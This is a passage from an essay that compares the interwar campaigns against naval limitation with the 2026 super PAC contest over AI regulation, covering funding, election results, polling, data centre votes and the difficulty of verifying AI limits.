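Opponents of naval limitation in the United States and Britain lost the important decisions. The Senate approved the treaties of 1922 and 1930 with very few votes against, and Britain signed both. Blocking a treaty ought to have been easier than winning a fleet, since a third of the Senate or one government's refusal could do it, and campaigners did not have to find any money. The talks that failed did so mainly because governments disagreed. These included the Geneva talks of 1927, which William Shearer boasted of wrecking. The opponents got the outcome they wanted only in Japan, where they were running the navy.

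Some of the campaigners' opponents thought they had more influence. Philip Noel-Baker told the royal commission on the arms trade that a campaign by people with "air interests" had been a principal factor in defeating the proposals for air disarmament. He was sincere, but he had spent years working for the conference and was trying to persuade the commission to act against arms firms. Andrade's simpler explanation is that the deeper the antagonism between countries, the less likely a conference was to succeed. This fits the agreements at Washington and London, reached while relations were fairly good, and the failures after 1931. It fits the failure at Geneva in 1927 less well, since the United States and Britain were not close to being enemies then.

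Naval officers were more effective than the societies that supported them. They wrote the 1927 programme and the Vinson–Trammell Act, and helped get warships into the relief laws. They also shaped the positions that diplomats took into the conferences, although politicians could overrule them. Time reported that at London in 1930, the General Board had agreed to lower its demand from twenty-three large cruisers to twenty-one. Navy Secretary Adams insisted on twenty-one until the British threatened to break up the conference, then accepted eighteen.

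The General Board could start from twenty-three only because Congress had authorized that many. If the Senate had cut the 1929 bill to nine cruisers, the total would have been seventeen, one fewer than the treaty eventually allowed, and Adams would have had a much weaker case for twenty-one. So the supporters of the 1929 act may have had their largest effect on the negotiations, by giving the delegation five authorized cruisers to concede, which the navy never built.

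The treaty limits turned out to be useful to the big-navy side. Andrade doubts that Congress would have finished the 1916 programme or paid for fortified bases in the western Pacific without the treaties, and concludes that the navy suffered more from Congress's neglect than from the limits. Until 1933 the United States was so far below its ceilings that raising or lowering them slightly would have made little difference to what it built. After 1934 the ceilings mattered a great deal, because the Vinson–Trammell Act used them to define the fleet it authorized. Further cuts at London or afterwards would have made that fleet smaller. The US Navy League had spent a decade describing the ceilings as a target. It cannot take much credit for the act, but Vinson and Standley defined an adequate navy in the same way.

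## Is the organized opposition to AI restraint in 2026 comparable?

In 1931 the US Navy League was raising $30,000 a year, well under $1 million in today's prices. Leading the Future, the largest American campaign against strict AI rules, received $75 million from two investors and one married couple. It makes some of the same arguments as the big-navy side, especially that the country will fall behind a foreign rival. But its opponents outspent it in the 2026 midterm elections, partly with money from people at an AI company, and it lost most of its close races that November.

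AI restraint here means binding limits on how companies develop or release AI, which could range from safety rules to an agreed pause. The groups that spent money on the midterms mostly argued about the milder limits, much as most naval campaigners argued about cruiser totals while a few called for universal disarmament.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Within the network, Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. In the first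 three months of 2026, the main committee raised a further $25 million, all from venture capital, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The network wants light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws on AI. It took up the cause after the Senate removed such an override from a bill. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the industry's argument that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and give China an advantage. Leading the Future also argues that regulation protects established companies, which can afford to comply more easily than new ones.

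The argument against a patchwork of state laws is a case for uniform rules, which a strict federal law would also provide. Leading the Future and its main opponent both accept certain safeguards, such as protections for children online. They disagree most sharply over what a federal law would have to contain before it could replace state laws. In this respect Leading the Future is closer to the US Navy League, which accepted the Washington treaty and fought over what followed, than to Katō Kanji.

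Voters heard little about AI in these groups' advertisements. An American Mission advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate, called him a "MAGA warrior" and said he supported investment in technology to "defeat China", but did not mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a forum post from earlier in the campaign, found that most advertisements from the AI groups on either side were about subjects such as healthcare, the cost of living and corruption.

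The US Navy League sent its tonnage tables to any newspaper that would print them, whereas Leading the Future seems to have been trying to influence politicians more than public opinion. The technology writer Molly White, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), said that a major purpose of the AI super PACs was to send a message to other candidates who were thinking of taking a side on regulation. Such a campaign can work without persuading any voters about AI, as long as politicians believe that its money decides elections.

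### Public First and the populists

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party, and it wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. Its best-known backer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a related nonprofit. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups that opposed more regulation. By November Anthropic's gifts had reached $40 million.

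Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend this money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition may matter less than it appears to, since money for public education can free other donations for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), and some of the company's researchers gave to Public First's committees. Its allies include You Can Push Back, backed by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

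Two more groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent their money attacking candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage calls them populists because they object mainly to who controls AI, whereas Public First's supporters fear that the technology itself could be catastrophic. Guardrails Alliance receives money from AI-industry employees, a teachers' union and an association of university professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy.

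The two kinds of group could easily split. A populist might accept powerful AI under public ownership, but public ownership would not address another person's worry about losing control of it. The American peace movement had a similar weakness in the 1930s, when Libby and the internationalists found that they had opposed the same warships for different reasons.

### How much did each side spend?

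Gage, citing a tracker run by the publication Transformer, puts spending at $27.9 million for Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million for its opponents. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker collects independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against candidates, from the federal filings of a selected list of PACs. The totals run to 6 November and must include the primaries, because the two main networks spent over $50 million on those alone. They leave out state elections and anything that nonprofits did not have to report.

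Several other counts look inconsistent with this one but mostly measure different things. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) divides the spending by the party it helped, which could easily be mistaken for a division between supporters and opponents of regulation. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counts only groups that favour the industry. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) gives an earlier total for money raised. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts donations instead of spending and includes donors on both sides.

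| Count | What it covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gage | Independent expenditures in federal races | Whole campaign to 6 November | $27.9 million for the industry's side, $44.4 million for its opponents |
| White | AI PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate seats | Whole campaign to 3 November | $79 million: $50.2 million helped Democrats, $28.8 million Republicans |
| Sledge | The Leading the Future and Public First networks | Primaries only | $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores |
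| Rouhandeh | Independent expenditures by pro-industry groups | Whole campaign to late October | Over $29 million |
| Jenkins | AI PACs on both sides | To mid-August | $107 million raised, $55.5 million spent in federal races |
| Campaign Legal Center | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | To September | Over $180 million |

All six counts predate the reports that committees had to file by 3 December. Those reports may list more donors, but they should change the spending totals only slightly, because PACs must disclose late expenditures within 24 hours.

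Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. But as of August, the AI PACs on White's list, including those opposing it, had raised a total of only $107 million, so at least some of the $140 million was probably in pledges or in organizations she didn't count. Announcing a large total could still help the group if it made candidates nervous.

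### What the money bought

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The total is slightly more than Sledge's count of $21.3 million, probably because the two counts treat allied groups differently.

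Leading the Future wanted to punish Bores, and he lost the Democratic nomination, finishing second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was poor evidence that supporting AI rules would end a political career.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In November Leading the Future lost the three close races that Gage lists: Darline Graham's for the Senate in South Carolina, and House races in Montana and North Carolina. It had spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million on Graham, depending on the count. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Alliance for a Better Future, another industry-friendly group, backed three Republican Senate candidates, who all lost.

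The two populist groups targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six and Guardrails Alliance five; both opposed Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans. Democrats gained more than forty House seats that night, and many of these candidates would have lost anyway.

The results for candidates supported by the two main networks suggest that party mattered much more than AI policy. Of the thirteen Gage names in the general election, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. In Florida's 25th district, for example, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. Public First, which had tried to build support in both parties, therefore gained mostly Democratic allies.

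Super PACs can also improve their records by backing candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races, but its candidates won only 10 of 18 competitive races. White argues that much of such a network's power comes from lawmakers' fear of it, so visible defeats reduce that power.

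Some of Leading the Future's backers had lost enthusiasm before election day. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the network still had just over $20 million and said it was preparing for 2028. The US Navy League also survived a public humiliation, and within three years Congress had authorized the fleet the League wanted.

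Republicans have begun to argue about what to learn from the vote. Two days after it, Spicer (2026) urged the party in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* to write President Trump's accord with AI companies into law and so win the issue by 2028.

### What voters said about AI

Americans were uneasy about AI. An NBC News poll in March found that 57 per cent of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits, according to Fortune (2026). In a CNN poll in September, more than 75 per cent had fears or concerns about its growth. That month, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that huge majorities of both parties' voters wanted politicians to take on the industry, and that neither party was willing to.

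It is harder to say how much voters cared. Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had gained importance faster than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th out of 39. In NBC's exit poll in November, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. Concern may well have grown, but the two polls are not comparable, because Blue Rose ranked AI against other issues, while voters in the exit poll could call several things major factors. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres.

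These polls have the same weakness as the Peace Ballot of 1934–35. They show general support for action, but respondents did not have to choose a particular limit or accept its drawbacks. Someone who worries about AI might want safety tests for new models, protection for jobs, or only a quieter neighbourhood.

Opinion on data centres was easier to observe, because people voted on them. Brookings cites a September 2025 poll that found the public evenly split, with 44 per cent in favour. A year later, Gallup found that 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their area. In November, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures. Almost twenty of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Gage counts ten states, while a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts nine. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in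 its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, imposed conditions on companies that want tax breaks.

The places that held these votes probably had more opposition than average, but the votes had legal force, which the Peace Ballot lacked. In the first three months of 2026, opponents had already blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures that Brookings reports.

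Not all of this opposition to data centres is support for AI restraint. Gallup's respondents mainly cited the environment and their quality of life. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that the industry hopes to win local fights by paying for its own power and water and setting up community funds. If those offers satisfied the neighbours, much of the opposition could disappear without any change in the rules for AI.

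### How the two contests compare

| Feature | Big-navy side between the wars | Leading the Future and its allies in 2026 | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass membership | Small leagues, with large allies such as the American Legion | Donors and committees | Weak |
| Funding by people who would profit | Some, often for the companies' own lobbying | Most of the known large gifts | Stronger in 2026 |
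| Official experts | Naval officers | Company staff and investors | Weak |
| Foreign rival | Britain and Japan | China | Strong |
| Attacks on motives | Both sides made them | Both sides make them, mostly about money | Fairly strong |
| Result of no agreement | Freedom to build, if the legislature paid | Freedom to build with private money | Partial |

Neither of the main AI networks has a mass membership like the League of Nations Union's. The closest equivalents are the local campaigns against data centres and the unions behind Guardrails Alliance. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) notes that the wider backlash has allies on the left and the right. Leading the Future also lacks an ally like the American Legion. When voters turned against data centres, the network had money for advertisements but few ordinary people to speak for it.

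Olson's argument about small groups fits the funding of Leading the Future well. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Someone who owned 1 per cent of either would recover a $25 million donation if the donation raised the company's value by 0.25 per cent. The shipbuilders who hired William Shearer faced the same kind of calculation, but they paid him in secret, whereas donors to super PACs appear in public filings.

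Both sides use nonprofits, which can still hide their donors. According to the forum post on the AI PAC tracker, nobody had disclosed the source of $3.48 million that Public First's affiliates had spent by then. In 1929 Richard Washburn Child demanded an inquiry into both sides' money, and the same demand would be reasonable now.

Anthropic's gifts are the largest difference in funding. Charles Schwab approved of the Washington treaty, but shipbuilders are not known to have given large sums to the peace movement. Anthropic may believe that its industry needs binding rules. It may also expect to cope with them better than its competitors, as Leading the Future implies in its argument about established companies. Anthropic could have both motives, and the donations alone cannot show which mattered more. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports rules that burden it as much as they burden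 its rivals.

### Whose experts?

The US Navy League's reliance on the General Board gave its claims authority, but the president could order those experts to keep quiet.

Most of the people who know the strongest AI systems well work for the companies that built them. A president cannot order them to be silent, and Congress cannot assume their advice is disinterested. They are also openly divided. Some OpenAI employees gave to Dream NYC, an ally of Public First, while their company's president was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Supporters of AI restraint therefore have more help from inside the profession than supporters of naval limitation did, who had few senior American officers on their side besides Admiral Pratt.

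Experts may have less influence on the AI debate because they are divided. When nearly all the admirals agreed, a congressman who wanted fewer ships had to explain why he knew better. A member of Congress today can find a well-qualified person on either side of most proposals, and may choose the one whose conclusion is more convenient.

### China and the argument about falling behind

The foreign-rival argument is the feature that has changed least. Big-navy campaigners compared American cruisers with Britain's and Japan's, and Leading the Future warns about China. The warning holds only if rules would slow American companies enough to matter and Chinese companies would not slow down as well. A long pause would delay American companies a great deal, but a requirement to publish safety plans might delay them very little.

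The argument that restraint helps a rival is stronger against domestic AI rules than it was against the naval treaties. The Washington treaty limited Japan as well as the United States, and the League of Nations Union could truthfully say that it wanted disarmament only by international agreement. Public First cannot say the same of an American law, which may cover Chinese models sold in the United States but cannot control what companies do in China. Supporters of such a law have to argue that the rules are worth having even if China does nothing, or that they would make a later agreement easier to reach.

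The argument would be much weaker against an agreement that China had signed and other countries could verify. Leading the Future would then have to show that China was likely to cheat, or that the United States would be better off staying ahead than accepting limits. Captain Knox made the second kind of argument in 1922 against a treaty that the Senate approved almost unanimously.

### Accusations about money

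Campaigners in the 1920s accused each other of serving Moscow or the arms makers. The main accusation now is about money. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic". The Campaign Legal Center accuses a small group of companies and investors of trying to "buy political influence". Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to the Semafor report that Merchant quotes.

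These charges rest on better evidence than Lucia Maxwell's spider web chart, because anyone can look up the donations. But a donation does not prove a motive, and Clyde Tavenner had the same difficulty with the US Navy League's officers in 1915.

Attacks on AI money could also hurt the cause of restraint, because Public First depends on that money. The Campaign Legal Center puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the same category, and a candidate who promises to refuse all money from the industry has to refuse the safety side's too. The groups that want AI rules could end up avoiding each other to protect their reputations, as Maud Wood Park's committee avoided WILPF in 1924.

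### Who gains if nothing is agreed?

Fortune said in June that a slow Congress helped Leading the Future, while separate state laws helped Anthropic and Public First Action. But both can happen at once, since states are likely to keep passing laws if Congress does not act. Leading the Future would then avoid a strict federal law but fail to get rid of the state ones. Public First Action would keep the state laws but lack the national safeguards it wants.

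Deadlock in Congress helps AI companies more than it helped the American navy between the wars. When the Geneva naval conference failed in 1927, the navy was free to build more cruisers, but it still had to persuade Congress to pay for them. People who wanted a small navy could therefore succeed by getting Congress to do nothing. AI companies raise money from investors and customers, so they can carry on unless supporters of restraint get a law passed, which opponents only need to block.

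This advantage makes Leading the Future's defeats in November less damaging than they look. It does not need a majority that shares its views if a divided Congress fails to agree on federal rules. The state laws and local decisions about data centres are real obstacles. A company needs land, electricity and usually permission to build a data centre. This gives local governments a little of the power that Congress had over warships, though a company turned away by one town can try another.

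### Ownership and the lack of tonnage

Governments owned the warships they agreed to scrap at Washington. They do not own the leading AI models, so a treaty on AI would need domestic laws that bind private companies. Campaigners who lost the fight over the treaty could try again when Congress wrote those laws and when courts or regulators interpreted them. Each company may be willing to accept a limit if it is sure its rivals will obey, which is how the navies reasoned about each other.

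It is also unclear what an AI treaty would count. The Washington treaty could set its ceilings in tons because everyone knew how to weigh a ship and nobody could hide a battleship for long. AI has no unit as good as tonnage. Data centres are large and visible, and their chips can be counted, but a company may use the same data centre to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Better methods can also produce a more capable model with the same computing power, so a ceiling on computing power would become looser every year.

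Tonnage was also an imperfect measure, as the long dispute over cruisers showed, but a navy that stayed within its tonnage could not secretly double its strength in a year. An AI company might roughly double the capability of its systems in that time while staying within a limit on computing, and other countries could find it hard to detect.

The lack of a unit affects campaigners too. The US Navy League could always say how many tons the fleet was below its treaty limit. Leading the Future can say that the United States must stay ahead of China, but nobody can say exactly how large a lead would be enough. The claim is therefore harder to refute, but no amount of progress would settle the argument.

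### What can outsiders know about China?

The American contest is unusually easy to study. Transformer's tracker collects new federal filings every six hours, and journalists can compare donors with results the morning after an election. China has no contested national elections or published campaign accounts, so opponents of restraint there would not leave this kind of record. The Japanese case suggests where such opponents might be found.

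Serving admirals led the Japanese opposition in 1930, so anyone who looked only at its civilian societies would have missed them. The most important opponents of AI restraint in China may likewise be officials, military officers or managers of favoured companies who argue inside the government. The absence of a Chinese group like Leading the Future is therefore very weak evidence about whether China would accept limits.

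Public enthusiasm would be just as hard to interpret. The navy had partly created the "fervent demand" for naval equality that Japan's delegates cited in 1934. If Chinese negotiators said that their public would never accept a limit on AI, foreigners could not check the claim against a free press or reliable elections.

Historians know what Katō Kanji was doing in 1930 partly from his letters, which foreign governments could not read at the time. But Japan then had competing parties, and its newspapers printed the quarrel, so outsiders could at least see that the government was divided. By 1934 the navy had removed most of the treaties' defenders, and censorship and fear kept others quiet. Observers of China today are in a position closer to that of outsiders watching Japan in 1934.

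Observers can still watch who gains and loses office. The retirements Ōsumi forced on naval officers in 1933 and 1934 were a better warning of Japan's later policy than any public meeting, and it might be a similar sign if China dismissed officials known to favour limits. Observers could also compare what Chinese negotiators propose with what their government requires of companies at home. Neither method would show how strong the two sides were in private.

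American campaigning may also affect the debate over restraint inside China. Katō wanted evidence of "Anglo-American oppression" because it helped him against ministers who preferred a treaty. An official in Beijing who opposed restraint could make the same use of an American advertisement about defeating China.
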